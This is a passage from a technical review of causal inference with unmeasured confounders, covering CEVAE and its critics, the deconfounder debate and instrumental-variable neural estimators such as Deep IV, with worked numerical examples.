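p(y | x, do(t)) = ∫ p(y | t, z) p(z | x) dz

The weights must be p(z | x), not p(z | x, t). For a patient in a poor postcode in the proxy example, weighting by p(z | x) gives drug A its correct success rate of 0.9, while weighting by p(z | x, t) gives the naive 0.69.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

The paper's only theorem is that recovering the joint distribution p(z, x, t, y) is enough to recover the conditional effect. The proof is the formula above, since every quantity on its right-hand side follows from the joint distribution. But the hospital's records contain only x, t and y, and the difficulty is whether these determine the joint distribution with z. The theorem assumes they do. In the postcode example they don't, so a CEVAE could fit the records perfectly and still get the effect wrong.

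Louizos and colleagues describe recovery of the joint distribution as an assumption and list cases where it is known to be possible, such as when three proxies are independent of each other given z. They also warn that training a neural network may not reach the best solution, even when the model can represent the truth.

Taken literally, the assumption is stronger than it needs to be. A model that swapped the labels "affluent" and "poor" throughout would have the wrong joint distribution but still give the correct effects. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) proves more generally that adjusting for any one-to-one transformation of the confounder gives the same answer as adjusting for the confounder itself. We should therefore judge CEVAE by whether it finds the right effect, whatever its z represents.

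### The original tests

The first test used simulated data with a binary confounder and one very noisy proxy. Logistic regression and TARNet estimated the average effect no more accurately as the sample grew from 1,000 to 30,000, while CEVAE had a much smaller error. CEVAE needed more data with a five-dimensional continuous latent variable than with a binary one like the true confounder. The simulation had little bias to remove, though. According to its formulas, treatment raises the success rate from about 2% to nearly 100%, and ignoring the confounder altogether would bias the estimated effect by only 1.2 percentage points.

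On IHDP, CEVAE's PEHE was 2.7 for children in the training sample, compared with 0.71 for counterfactual regression and 2.2 for the balancing network of 2016. This is a poor result, but IHDP is the wrong kind of test for CEVAE because its simulated outcomes depend directly on the recorded features, with no hidden confounder. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, point out that the same records can imply different effects depending on whether x contains the confounders or only proxies for them, as in the postcode example. A method built for proxies therefore need not give correct estimates on data without a hidden confounder. CEVAE was competitive on Jobs, the job-training benchmark.

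To test CEVAE with proxies, Louizos and colleagues built a benchmark from records of twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991. The treatment is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death in the first year. Since the records cover both twins, the lighter twin's outcome stands in for what would have happened to the heavier one at a lower weight. This is closer to a true counterfactual than most real data come, though the twins are still two different babies. Deaths are rare, so the researchers kept only the 11,984 same-sex pairs in which both twins weighed under 2 kg. Mortality was 18.9% among the lighter twins and 16.4% among the heavier ones, an average effect of −2.5 percentage points.

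To imitate an observational study, they hid one twin from each pair. The choice depended mainly on the length of the pregnancy, recorded in ten categories. Without the small influence of the other 45 features, the heavier twin would stay visible in about 38% of pairs in the shortest category and 98% in the longest. Babies born after longer pregnancies are more likely to survive, so a raw comparison exaggerates the benefit of being heavier.

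The researchers then replaced the length of pregnancy in the data with noisy proxies. They coded its ten categories as ten bits with exactly one on, made three copies of the code, and flipped each of the 30 bits at random with a fixed probability. They repeated the test with flip probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5. They used three copies because three independent views of a hidden category are enough, under suitable conditions, to recover it.

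With few flips, all the methods predicted the hidden twin's outcome about equally well, but CEVAE was slightly worse at estimating the average effect. As the noise increased, logistic regression and TARNet deteriorated much faster than CEVAE, whose error in the average effect was still quite low at a flip probability of 0.5.

That last result is hard to interpret. When each bit flips half the time, the 30 bits contain no information about the length of a pregnancy, so CEVAE can't have recovered the confounder from them. It may have used the other 45 features, some of which are related to early birth. The paper mentions one, a weakness of the cervix that is a known risk factor. If so, CEVAE made better use of ordinary covariates than its rivals did, but the result isn't evidence that it can overcome noise in a proxy. The small size of the effect is another reason for caution, since a method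 that reported no effect would be wrong by only 2.5 percentage points. Repeating the test at 0.5 without the other features would help to separate these explanations.

### A linear example with a known answer

Rissanen and Marttinen asked whether CEVAE's estimates approach the truth as the data grow. They began with data for which a formula is known to give the right answer. A confounder z has variance 1, and there are two proxies, x₁ and x₂. Everything is linear with normal noise, and the treatment is continuous, like a dose. Building on work by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl, they show that the effect of t on y is

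effect = [Cov(t, y) · Cov(x₁, x₂) − Cov(x₂, y) · Cov(x₁, t)] / [Var(t) · Cov(x₁, x₂) − Cov(x₁, t) · Cov(x₂, t)]

Suppose every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, except that the true effect is 2:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, t = z + noise, y = 2t + z + noise

Then Var(t) = 2 and Cov(t, y) = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An analyst who simply regressed y on t would get a slope of 5/2 = 2.5. The other covariances are Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(x₁, t) = Cov(x₂, t) = 1 and Cov(x₂, y) = 2 + 1 = 3, so the formula gives

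(5 × 1 − 3 × 1) / (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 2

The formula removes the confounder's contribution from both the numerator and the denominator of the slope. The confounder z contributes 3 of the covariance of 5 between treatment and outcome, and 1 of the treatment's variance of 2, which leaves a slope of 2/1 = 2. The analyst doesn't observe z, but the two proxies have only z in common, so their covariance measures how strongly they reflect it.

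Treating the proxies as if they were the confounder works less well:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.50 |
| Regression that includes x₁ | 2.33 |
| Regression that includes x₁ and x₂ | 2.25 |
| Covariance formula | 2.00 |

With n such proxies, the regression is wrong by 1/(n + 2). Ten proxies would bring the estimate down to 2.08. Many independent proxies therefore make naive adjustment fairly accurate, but more patients alone would not.

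### Where CEVAE converges and where it doesn't

Rissanen and Marttinen prove that a simple version of CEVAE, with linear networks and a one-dimensional z, is consistent on data of this kind. With unlimited data, a model that reaches the best possible value of the bound gives the correct effect. The model has the same form as the process that generated the data, so it must reproduce all the observed covariances to reach that value, and the formula then gives only one possible effect. In the experiments, a full CEVAE with three-layer networks and a ten-dimensional z also converged to the correct effect, though its estimates were somewhat less accurate at a given sample size.

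The full model seems to have succeeded because of posterior collapse. Training left nine of its ten latent dimensions unused, so it effectively had a single confounder, as the data did. A linear CEVAE with two latent dimensions, started from a specially chosen point, sometimes converged to the wrong effect even though its bound was indistinguishable from a correct model's. When the researchers discouraged collapse in a ten-dimensional linear model by weakening the KL penalty early in training, 20 runs on the same data gave scattered, wrong estimates of the effect, again with bounds as good as that of the correct one-dimensional model.

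The worked example shows why the bound can't distinguish these models. Suppose a second hidden variable, unrelated to either proxy, raises t and y with coefficients of √½ each. Suppose also that the effect of treatment is 1.5 instead of 2, the first confounder's coefficient on y is 1.5, and the noise variances are reduced to 0.5 for t and 0.75 for y. Every variance and covariance among x₁, x₂, t and y is the same as before, so data of any size would fit both models equally well. An analyst who limits z to one dimension rules out the second model by assumption.

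The next test used binary data, with a binary confounder and two binary proxies. In the main version, confounding was severe enough to reverse the apparent effect of treatment. The probabilities listed in the paper imply that treatment lowers the rate of the outcome from 35% to 18%, but the raw rates are 26% without treatment and 29% with it. Estimates from an established formula converged to the true effect as the sample grew. CEVAE, with its normally distributed z, gave reasonable estimates, but they did not converge to the true effect. The researchers got similar results with four other sets of probabilities, except possibly in one case where there was hardly any confounding. A version with a binary z did very well on the main data, but on some of the other sets it seemed to get stuck in poor solutions during training. CEVAE was supposed to work without the analyst knowing what kind of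 variable the confounder is, and this is about the simplest case in which that matters.

Choosing a small z can also cause errors. Rissanen and Marttinen added a third proxy of pure noise with a very large variance, then mixed the three proxies together so that none was obviously useless. The noise dominated the reconstruction term, so a CEVAE with a one-dimensional z used that dimension to represent the noise and estimated the effect incorrectly. With a two-dimensional z, the model could represent both the noise and the confounder, and its estimate was correct.

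#### Duplicated proxies

Proxies that are correlated for reasons unrelated to the confounder cause a more general problem. In the extreme case, a dataset lists the same proxy twice. For a two-dimensional CEVAE on linear data with duplicated proxies, Rissanen and Marttinen prove that the bound can rise to infinity while the estimated effect approaches the one obtained by adjusting for the proxies directly.

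This happens because of how the terms of the bound change as one dimension of z stores x₁ more and more precisely. Each time the error halves, the reconstruction term gains log 2 for each copy of x₁, and the KL penalty rises by log 2. The two changes cancel if there is one copy, but with two copies the gain is twice the penalty, so storing the proxies more exactly always raises the bound. z then holds the same information as x, and adjusting for it removes no more confounding than adjusting for x does.

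The experiment used slightly noisy copies of the proxies and a true effect of 1. The estimate would be 1.24 with no adjustment and about 1.17 with direct adjustment for the proxies. CEVAE also converged to about 1.17. Duplication doubles the weight of the proxies, so the natural remedy is to multiply their reconstruction term by 0.5. At that setting, the estimate jumped to the true value. At lower settings it became wrong again, and near zero CEVAE did not use the proxies and returned the unadjusted 1.24.

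With real data, we don't know how redundant the proxies are. To see how much this matters, the researchers made a version of IHDP with a hidden confounder. They made the treatment and outcome depend on one of the 25 recorded features, removed that feature, and kept the other 24 as proxies. Because 747 children are too few to study convergence, they trained a separate VAE to generate more records like theirs. The hidden feature was roughly normally distributed, which suits CEVAE, but the estimates still converged to the values from direct adjustment. Some intermediate weights gave approximately correct estimates, but none did so consistently.

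They also tried generated images of handwritten digits as proxies, along with one ordinary numerical proxy. The digits' appearance depended on the confounder. With the image term at full weight, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data. Reducing the weight to 0.05 gave almost exactly the right answer, but weights of 0.1 and 0.01 did not.

The right weight was 0.5 for the duplicated proxies and 0.05 for the images, while no fixed value was right for the IHDP features. The researchers could tell which weights worked only because they knew the true effects. A hospital would not know them, and it could not choose a weight by comparing bounds, because changing the weight changes what the bound measures.

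The last experiment used the twins again, with a flip probability of 0.2. The errors in the average effect were about as large as those in the original paper, but they did not clearly shrink with more data. Ten training runs on the same 10,000 pairs gave different estimates, as did ten runs on 50,000 pairs, which the researchers created by resampling the originals. Choosing the run with the best bound didn't help, because some runs with slightly better bounds had worse estimates.

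These counterexamples cover two of the situations CEVAE was designed for, a confounder of unknown type and a complicated set of proxies, though they don't show that it fails on most datasets.

### Later models and what they assume

Some later versions keep CEVAE's central assumption but change the training. In *Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder with Uniform Treatment*, Im, Cho and Razavian (2021) try to correct the covariate shift in effect estimation by weighting each patient by 1/(2p(t | x)), which makes the two treatments equally common at every value of x. They report smaller errors than CEVAE on simulated data and IHDP. The weighting may help train the networks, but it doesn't remove hidden confounding. Patients with the same postcode and drug get the same weight, so within each postcode those on A are still richer than those on B. The method therefore still relies on recovering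 the joint distribution.

*Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (Wu and Fukumizu, 2021) proposes Intact-VAE, a VAE designed so that the data determine its latent variable z. In an ordinary VAE, very different versions of z can fit the records equally well. Intact-VAE lets the prior distribution of z depend on the patient's features instead of using the same standard normal for every patient. If the features shift that distribution in enough different ways, and different values of z always lead to different expected outcomes, then any two models that fit equally well have the same z up to stretching and shifting. Here z is meant to be a prognostic score, a summary of everything about the patient that bears on her outcome, rather than the confounder itself.

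Intact-VAE had lower errors than CEVAE in all the paper's simulated settings, including those with a hidden confounder. On IHDP, with two components borrowed from counterfactual regression, its PEHE was between 0.69 and 0.77. However, the proof that it finds the right effects applies only when all the confounders are measured, and the paper offers only "preliminary thoughts" on hidden confounding. Even when the latent variable is identifiable, the effect may not be. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes later theory under which broad classes of VAE are identifiable without such side information, again under assumptions about the form of the model. It also links posterior collapse to failures of identifiability, whereas in the linear tests CEVAE kept giving the right answer because of collapse.

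#### One proxy with a known error

Another approach is to assume more about the proxy. Vollmer and colleagues prove that one proxy is enough if the analyst knows its error mechanism, meaning how the proxy's distribution depends on the confounder. The postcode example shows how this works. Suppose we know that postcode matches wealth 90% of the time. Patients who took A and did well make up 9% of the population in poor postcodes and 1% in affluent ones. Let a be the share of the population who are poor, took A and did well, and b the same share for affluent patients. Then

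0.9a + 0.1b = 0.09

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.01

The solution is a = 0.10 and b = 0, so everyone who did well on A was poor. The same calculation for patients who did badly on A gives 0 for poor patients and 0.40 for affluent ones. A therefore always works for poor patients and never for affluent ones. Half the population is poor, so the success rate if everyone took A is 0.50. In the linear example, the noise variance can be used in place of the second proxy, because subtracting it from Var(x₁) leaves 2 − 1 = 1, which equals Cov(x₁, x₂).

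For continuous variables, the theorem requires a proxy with at least as many dimensions as the confounder. The proxy must equal a one-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise, and the noise must belong to a broad class that includes the normal distribution. Vollmer and colleagues turn this into a neural network called SPICE-Net and compare it with CEVAE. The figures below are median squared errors with 2,000 training units, on linear data with normal noise and on a version with a yes-or-no treatment:

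| Method | Continuous treatment | Binary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for the true confounder | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| SPICE-Net | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Adjusting for the proxy | 0.207 | 0.460 |
| CEVAE | 0.268 | 0.006 |
| No adjustment | 0.486 | 1.225 |

With a continuous treatment, CEVAE did worse than simply adjusting for the proxy. This is due less to the network than to the setup, because one proxy with unknown noise doesn't determine the effect in linear data with normal noise. When SPICE-Net also had to estimate the noise, its error rose to 0.192, close to the error from adjusting for the proxy. With a binary treatment, CEVAE did nearly as well as SPICE-Net, and the paper doesn't explain why.

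Analysts sometimes know the distribution of a proxy's error. The US Census Bureau, for example, adds noise from a published distribution to protect privacy. A hospital might measure the true confounder for a subset of patients and use those measurements to calibrate the proxy. If the proxy is postcode and the confounder is wealth, someone would first have to do a similar calibration against measured wealth.

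The noise can also help when it is not normal. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) shows that one proxy is then generally enough in linear models, even with several hidden confounders. Covariances fully describe the shape of normal data, but other distributions have further features, such as skewness, which supply the missing equations. The analyst doesn't need to know the error mechanism, but must assume that every relationship is linear.

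#### Several proxies

With three proxies, the error mechanism can be estimated from the data. Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, assume that the confounder has finitely many categories and that the three proxies are independent of one another within each category. If the confounder is a patient's disease subtype, the proxies might be a scan, heart-rate readings and the doctor's notes. Each proxy must also distinguish the categories, meaning that its distribution in any one category is not a weighted combination of its distributions in the others.

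Their method replaces the VAE with a tensor decomposition based on how the three proxies vary together. It first estimates how common each category is and how each proxy behaves within it, then the probability that each patient belongs to each category. It then fits two regressions, one for the treatment and one for the outcome, with separate coefficients for each category. Training a VAE can end in a poor solution, as it did with the twins, but this procedure is guaranteed to reach the right one, with a bound on the error at a given sample size.

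The guarantee assumes that the number of categories is known, although the data can suggest it. The estimation method also requires the analyst to specify the form of the treatment and outcome regressions. A more general theorem relaxes this requirement for identification, but Saha and colleagues leave an algorithm for that case to future work. They applied the method to data on smoking in pregnancy and birth weight and found three hidden groups, which they interpret as socio-economic classes.

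*Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (Meng, Chung and colleagues, 2025) keeps an autoencoder but doesn't rely on it to identify the effect. The method requires two separate sets of proxies, one associated with the treatment and one with the outcome, and estimates the effect through a "bridge" function that connects them. The autoencoder lets the estimates for the proxies, treatment and outcome share information, which improves accuracy when data are limited. The paper also bounds the average error in the effect when the bridge assumptions fail.

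## The deconfounder and its critics

CEVAE needs recorded proxies for the hidden confounder. When a dataset covers many treatments instead of one, the treatments may take the place of proxies, because anything that influences several of them leaves a pattern in the data. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposed the deconfounder, which uses this pattern to construct a substitute for the confounder. The journal version appeared in 2019 with several critical commentaries, and the two sides exchanged papers for years afterward.

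### Films and their casts

Wang and Blei's main example is a producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Each film is a unit, and casting each actor is a separate treatment. If genre is not recorded, it is an unobserved confounder, since action films employ certain actors and tend to earn more than comedies.

Genre still affects which actors appear together. Suppose that half of all films are action films, and that each of two actors appears in 20% of action films and 2% of the others, independently within each genre. They will appear together in 2.0% of films. Each actor appears in 11% of films overall, so if their appearances were independent of genre and of each other, they would appear together in only 1.2%.

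The deconfounder has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the casts, ignoring revenue. The model gives each film a short list of hidden numbers, z, and assumes that the castings are independent of one another given z.
2. Check the model by hiding some castings, fitting it to the rest, and comparing the real hidden castings with ones it generates. The score is the share of generated castings that are less probable under the model than the real ones. A good model scores about 0.5. Wang and Blei accept anything above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective.
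3. Calculate ẑ, the expected value of z given a film's cast, and adjust for it as if it were a measured confounder.

The factor z doesn't have to match genre or any other named variable. Wang and Blei argue by contradiction that it will still account for any hidden variable that influences both revenue and several castings. Suppose z makes the castings independent but misses such a variable. That variable would make those castings correlated even among films with the same z, which contradicts the assumption that z makes them independent.

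The argument doesn't cover a hidden variable that influences only one casting, because such a variable creates no correlation between castings. Wang and Blei therefore assume that the data include every such single-cause confounder. They think this assumption is more plausible when there are many treatments. For example, a famous director tends to hire from a circle of good actors. If the data include several of these actors, the director's reputation affects several treatments. If the data include only one of them, the reputation is a single-cause confounder.

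Geneticists were already doing something similar. To estimate how thousands of genetic variants affect a trait such as height, they adjust for the main patterns of genetic variation, which reflect shared ancestry. Wang and Blei presented the deconfounder as a general justification for this practice and claimed that it needs weaker assumptions than ordinary adjustment.

### A confounder the factor model misses

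Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, showed that independence among the treatments is not enough. Their first counterexample is abstract, but it can be restated in terms of films. Suppose two actors have no effect on whether a film is a hit, half of all films are hits, and the studio always knows in advance which ones will be. If a film will be a hit, the studio casts exactly one of the two actors, chosen by coin flip. Otherwise it flips a coin to cast both or neither.

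| First actor | Second actor | Share of films | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25% | Flop |
| No | Yes | 25% | Hit |
| Yes | No | 25% | Hit |
| Yes | Yes | 25% | Flop |

Each actor appears in half the hits and half the flops, and whether one is cast is independent of whether the other is. There is therefore no dependence for a factor model to capture, and a model whose factor is the same for every film passes the check. Adjusting for that factor changes nothing. Casting exactly one of the actors appears to guarantee a hit, and any other choice appears to guarantee a flop, but the true hit rate is 50% for every cast.

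The studio's expectation influences both castings, but the effects cancel, so it creates no correlation between them. The example also satisfies the assumption about single-cause confounders as Wang and Blei first stated it, because that version applied to each treatment separately and here only the combination is confounded.

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied with a stricter assumption, which they credit to Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang. It requires a single variable that both makes the treatments independent of one another and removes the confounding of the whole combination of treatments. A second assumption, which they call pinpointing, is that the treatments determine this variable exactly. The counterexamples violate these assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding, but argued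 that they create a different problem, a lack of overlap.

### Different effects from the same data

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, had already asked whether the data determine the effects at all. A small linear example in the same spirit shows why they may not. Let the treatments be the sizes of three actors' roles and the hidden confounder be the film's budget. Each role equals the budget plus independent noise, and the budget and each noise term have variance 1. Here are two possible explanations of revenue:

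Roles have no effect: revenue = budget + noise with variance 1

Budget has no direct effect: revenue = (role 1 + role 2 + role 3)/4 + noise with variance 1.25

In both cases each role has a covariance of 1 with revenue, and revenue has a variance of 2. With normal noise the records would look identical, although each role has an effect of 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The same factor model fits the roles perfectly in both. The predictive check can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't use revenue. In one of D'Amour's examples, the effects compatible with the data ranged from the wrong sign to nearly twice the true size.

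D'Amour then considered cases where the treatments determine the factor model uniquely. Suppose 30% of all films have large budgets, but 50% of films with a particular cast do, and half the films with that cast are hits. If those hits are exactly the cast's small-budget films, the cast always succeeds on a small budget and never on a large one, so giving it to every film would produce a hit rate of 70%. If they are exactly the large-budget films, the rate would be 30%. The factor model can supply both budget percentages, but no one can observe which of the hits had large budgets.

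His general theorem is that, without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the data identify the effects of the whole set of treatments only if there is no confounding.

### Pinpointing the factor removes overlap

If the budget could be inferred exactly from the cast, the ambiguity about the hits would disappear, but no cast would ever appear with both a large and a small budget. The backdoor formula requires the average revenue of each cast at each budget, and half of those combinations would never occur. D'Amour proves that combinations are missing in this way whenever the confounder can be inferred exactly from the treatments. When it can't be, the relationship between the confounder and the outcome remains ambiguous.

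Wang and Blei acknowledge that a pinpointed factor violates overlap for the whole set of treatments, so their original theorems include restrictions. One theorem assumes that the confounder works like a group label and that the treatments have the same effects in every group. Another covers the effects of only some of the treatments. A third applies only to comparisons between casts with the same value of ẑ, so the producer might be able to swap one action star for another but not for a comedian.

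Ogburn and colleagues at first called the theorem about group labels "largely correct" because of its strong assumptions. After the 2020 reply, they argued that it fails under the new definitions. If the confounder is by definition a function of the treatments, the formula requires quantities such as the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10, which no outcome model can make meaningful. In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), Imai and Jiang praised the method for opening a new area of research but warned that restrictions on the outcome model might severely limit its use.

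### Why ordinary regression does as well

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, made a more practical objection. Since ẑ is calculated from the treatments, it adds no information to a regression that already includes them:

E[Y | A, ẑ(A)] = E[Y | A]

In a linear model, ẑ is a weighted sum of the treatments, so a regression that includes both has no unique solution. The deconfounder papers get around this by penalising large coefficients or adding random noise to ẑ. Grimmer and colleagues prove that both versions approach the right answer as the number of treatments grows, and that an ordinary regression that ignores the confounder does too.

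In the example with the actors' roles, ordinary regression estimates an effect of 0.25 per role whichever explanation is true. If the roles have no effect, the bias is 0.25. With m roles instead of three, the bias is 1/(m + 1), or about 0.01 with 100 roles. The variance of the budget given the roles is also 1/(m + 1), so removing the bias and determining the budget exactly both require infinitely many roles. Even then, regression gets only the individual effects right. If a producer enlarged all 100 roles by one unit, regression would predict a gain of 100/101, or about 0.99, when the true gain is zero, because a film in which every role is large looks the same in the data as a film with a large budget.

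Adding treatments helps only if each confounder also substantially influences the new ones. D'Amour gives a case in which the confounders' influence on each treatment weakens as the number of treatments grows, and the bias stays the same size relative to the effects.

Another version of the deconfounder estimates the effects of a few treatments at a time, adjusting for ẑ and leaving out the rest. This is close to what geneticists do. Grimmer and colleagues tested it in a simulation where every treatment had a true effect of 10. These are the average errors:

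| Number of treatments | Confounder known | Ordinary regression | Deconfounder, few treatments at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 10.000 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10.000 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 10.000 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 10.000 |

When all the treatments have the same effect and depend equally on the confounder, the outcome depends on the sum of the treatments, and ẑ measures that same sum. Adjusting for ẑ therefore removes the treatments' combined effect on the outcome, and the estimated effect of each treatment is close to zero. The method does better if most effects are tiny or if positive and negative effects cancel, which may be realistic in genetics. But the analyst would have to assume this about the effects she is trying to estimate.

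### Replications and the Stan Lee estimate

Grimmer and colleagues also repeated the simulations from the deconfounder papers. One of these simulations had 1,000 patients and two drugs, one of which had no effect. For that drug, ordinary regression had a typical error of 0.125 and the original deconfounder 0.690. The critics' own, more stable version of the deconfounder reduced the error to 0.031, but only because its penalty pulls estimates towards zero, which was the drug's true effect. When they changed the true effect to −0.3, this version's error rose to 0.191. In a separate simulation, passing the predictive check did not reliably indicate that the deconfounder would work.

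The film data contain 2,828 films and 901 actors. The deconfounder ranked Stan Lee, the comic-book writer who made brief cameos in films about his characters, as the most valuable actor. It estimated that his presence multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29, adding a total of $15.5 billion for about 200 seconds on screen. Ordinary regression gave almost the same multiplier, 9.31. When the critics refitted the factor model, Courteney Cox ranked first instead, with a multiplier of 15.32.

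Adding the film's budget to the ordinary regression reduced the largest estimate to 6.93 and removed Lee from the top five. Budget affects the casting of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder the deconfounder should already have captured. After seeing a draft of the critique, Wang and Blei posted code that adjusts for budget and running time.

The film data may also violate the assumption that treatments don't affect one another, since hiring one star can influence who else joins the cast. Wang and Blei's first reply to Ogburn and colleagues, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), advises against using the method when this assumption fails.

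*Naive regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2023), the published version of the critique, concludes that neither the deconfounder nor ordinary regression consistently beats the other, and that neither can replace careful research design.

### Using some treatments as proxies for others

Confounders that affect many treatments do leave a pattern in them, as Wang and Blei originally argued, and under strong conditions an analyst can use that pattern. But a well-fitting factor model is not enough, contrary to the original claim, and a predictive check can't replace the search for confounders. Wang and Blei themselves wrote in 2020 that the deconfounder is "not a turnkey solution" and that researchers should still try to measure confounders.

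Wang and Blei (2021), in *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding*, gave the method a different justification. Their example is the effect of many foods on body fat, where a healthy lifestyle is the hidden confounder. To estimate the effect of burgers, they use other foods as proxies for lifestyle. The treatments no longer have to pinpoint the confounder, so the conflict with overlap doesn't arise. The result is consistent with D'Amour's theorem because it covers the effects of some of the treatments, not all of them together.

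The new theorem requires that some function of the treatments not affect the outcome. Two foods with no effect on body fat would be enough, and the analyst doesn't need to know which two. The proxies must also carry enough information about the confounder, and the fitted outcome model must contain a function with no effect.

In the three-role example, every linear explanation that fits the records changes all three effects by the same amount, for example from 0, 0, 0 to 0.25, 0.25, 0.25. If the producer knows that at least two of the roles have no effect, only the first explanation is left. The data can't confirm this, because both explanations fit equally well. Wang and Blei describe a related 2020 result by Wang Miao and colleagues, which assumes that at least half of the confounded treatments have no effect.

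D'Amour recommended either reporting the whole range of effects compatible with the data or collecting additional proxies. In one of his simulations, with 15,000 units, a weak penalty in the fitting procedure could move the estimate anywhere in that range. After he added two proxies, the penalty barely changed the estimate. *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (2025) describes how later work extended the use of paired proxies to conditional effects and to treatments that change over time.

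## Neural estimators that use instruments or paired proxies

CEVAE and the deconfounder construct a substitute for the hidden confounder and adjust for it. Two other families of methods use the observed data to solve for a function whose average gives the average outcome under each treatment, without reconstructing the confounder. One family needs an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment, influences the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome. The other needs two proxies for the confounder, one on the treatment side and one on the outcome side.

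With an instrument Z, the unknown function f has to satisfy

E[Y − f(T, X) | Z, X] = 0

With two proxies Z and W, the unknown function h, called a bridge function, has to satisfy

E[Y − h(T, W, X) | T, Z, X] = 0

The two equations have the same structure. Z does not fully determine the treatment in the first equation or the proxy W in the second, so the data provide only the average of the unknown function over the distribution of that variable given Z. Recovering a function from such averages is called an inverse problem.

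### What an instrument provides

Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, give the example of a trial that offers a drug to a random sample of patients. Some of them don't take it, perhaps because it causes discomfort, so the patients who take it may differ from those who don't. But the offer is an instrument, because it is random and affects health only through the drug.

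Their main example is an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. Conferences raise demand, and the airline's pricing system responds by raising fares, but nobody records the conferences. High fares and high sales therefore occur together, so a naive model might predict that raising fares sells more tickets. The cost of fuel can serve as an instrument because it changes fares, is unrelated to conferences, and affects sales only through fares.

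If every relationship is linear, the calculation is short. Suppose that when fuel costs rise by $10, fares rise by $5 and the airline sells 10 fewer seats. Each extra dollar on the fare then reduces sales by two seats. Economists usually estimate this effect with two-stage least squares, which first predicts the fare from the fuel cost and then regresses sales on the predicted fare.

Without straight lines, one further assumption does much of the work: the hidden influences must add to the outcome and not change the treatment's effect. Under this assumption,

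E[Y | Z, X] = ∫ f(t, X) · p(t | Z, X) dt

For each fuel cost, the records determine average sales and the distribution of fares, so f is the only unknown.

The two-drug example violates the additive assumption because drug A works only for poorer patients. Suppose a voucher led some poorer patients to switch from B to A but did not change which drug richer patients took. An analyst using the voucher as an instrument would estimate an effect of +1, although the average effect is zero. That estimate is the effect on the people whose treatment the voucher changed, which economists call a local average treatment effect.

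### Instability and completeness

Averaging smooths out detail, so two very different functions can have almost the same averages. Suppose the fare, in suitable units, equals the fuel cost plus normal noise with variance 1, and suppose f contains a wave, sin(kt). Averaging over the fares that occur at a given fuel cost multiplies the height of the wave by e^(−k²/2). This factor is 0.61 for k = 1, 0.14 for k = 2 and 0.011 for k = 3. Recovering the wave with k = 3 means dividing by 0.011, which multiplies the sampling error by about 90. All practical methods therefore favour smooth functions to some degree, so they can miss real detail.

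The completeness condition rules out the extreme case, in which part of f disappears from the averages. It requires that any function of the treatment that averages zero at every value of Z be zero itself. Otherwise, an analyst could add that function to f without changing the averages, so the data couldn't identify f. When the treatment and instrument are categorical, the instrument needs at least as many values as the treatment. A coin flip can't separate the effects of three different doses. In the example with the waves, every wave has some effect on the averages, so completeness holds and the data identify f, but estimating it is still hard.

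### Deep IV

Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep IV*, the published version of the work, solve the equation with two networks. The first takes the fuel cost and the other features and outputs a whole probability distribution over fares. The second represents f. To train it, the computer draws fares from the first network's distribution, averages the second network's predictions over them, and compares the average with actual sales:

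Σᵢ ( yᵢ − ∫ f(t, xᵢ) · p̂(t | xᵢ, zᵢ) dt )²

Predicting only the average fare would not be enough. If f were t², and a given fuel cost led equally often to fares of 10 and 30, the average of f would be 500, but f at the average fare would be 400.

Training the second network correctly requires two independent sets of simulated fares at each step, because the slope of a squared average is a product of two averages. Hartford and colleagues also tried a shortcut that squares the error for each simulated fare and then averages. It needs only one fare per step, but it minimises an upper bound on the real objective and is not guaranteed to find the right f.

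Deep IV has a practical advantage over balanced representations. Both of its objectives use only recorded variables, so an analyst can compare settings on held-out data without knowing any true effects. Held-out validation also protects against a weak instrument. If fuel costs barely moved fares, a large first network could memorise each observed fare, and the second network would then learn the confounded relationship between fares and sales. Validation would reject that first network because it would predict held-out fares poorly. A lower validation error indicates a better model, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from the truth.

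The airline simulation had seven types of customer, whose sensitivity to price varied through the year, and the researchers controlled the strength of the confounding. Deep IV was the most accurate method throughout and improved with more data. An ordinary network did much worse than two-stage least squares, even when confounding was weak, because the test used a fixed grid of prices instead of the prices customers would normally have faced.

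A harder version replaced each customer's type with an image of a handwritten digit. With 20,000 examples, Deep IV trained with the shortcut had a mean squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the same network trained on a simulated randomised experiment. The instrument therefore recovered most, but not all, of what an experiment would have provided. The correct objective gave an error of 0.39 with 16 simulated fares per set and larger errors with fewer fares, although the difference between 0.32 and 0.39 was not statistically significant.

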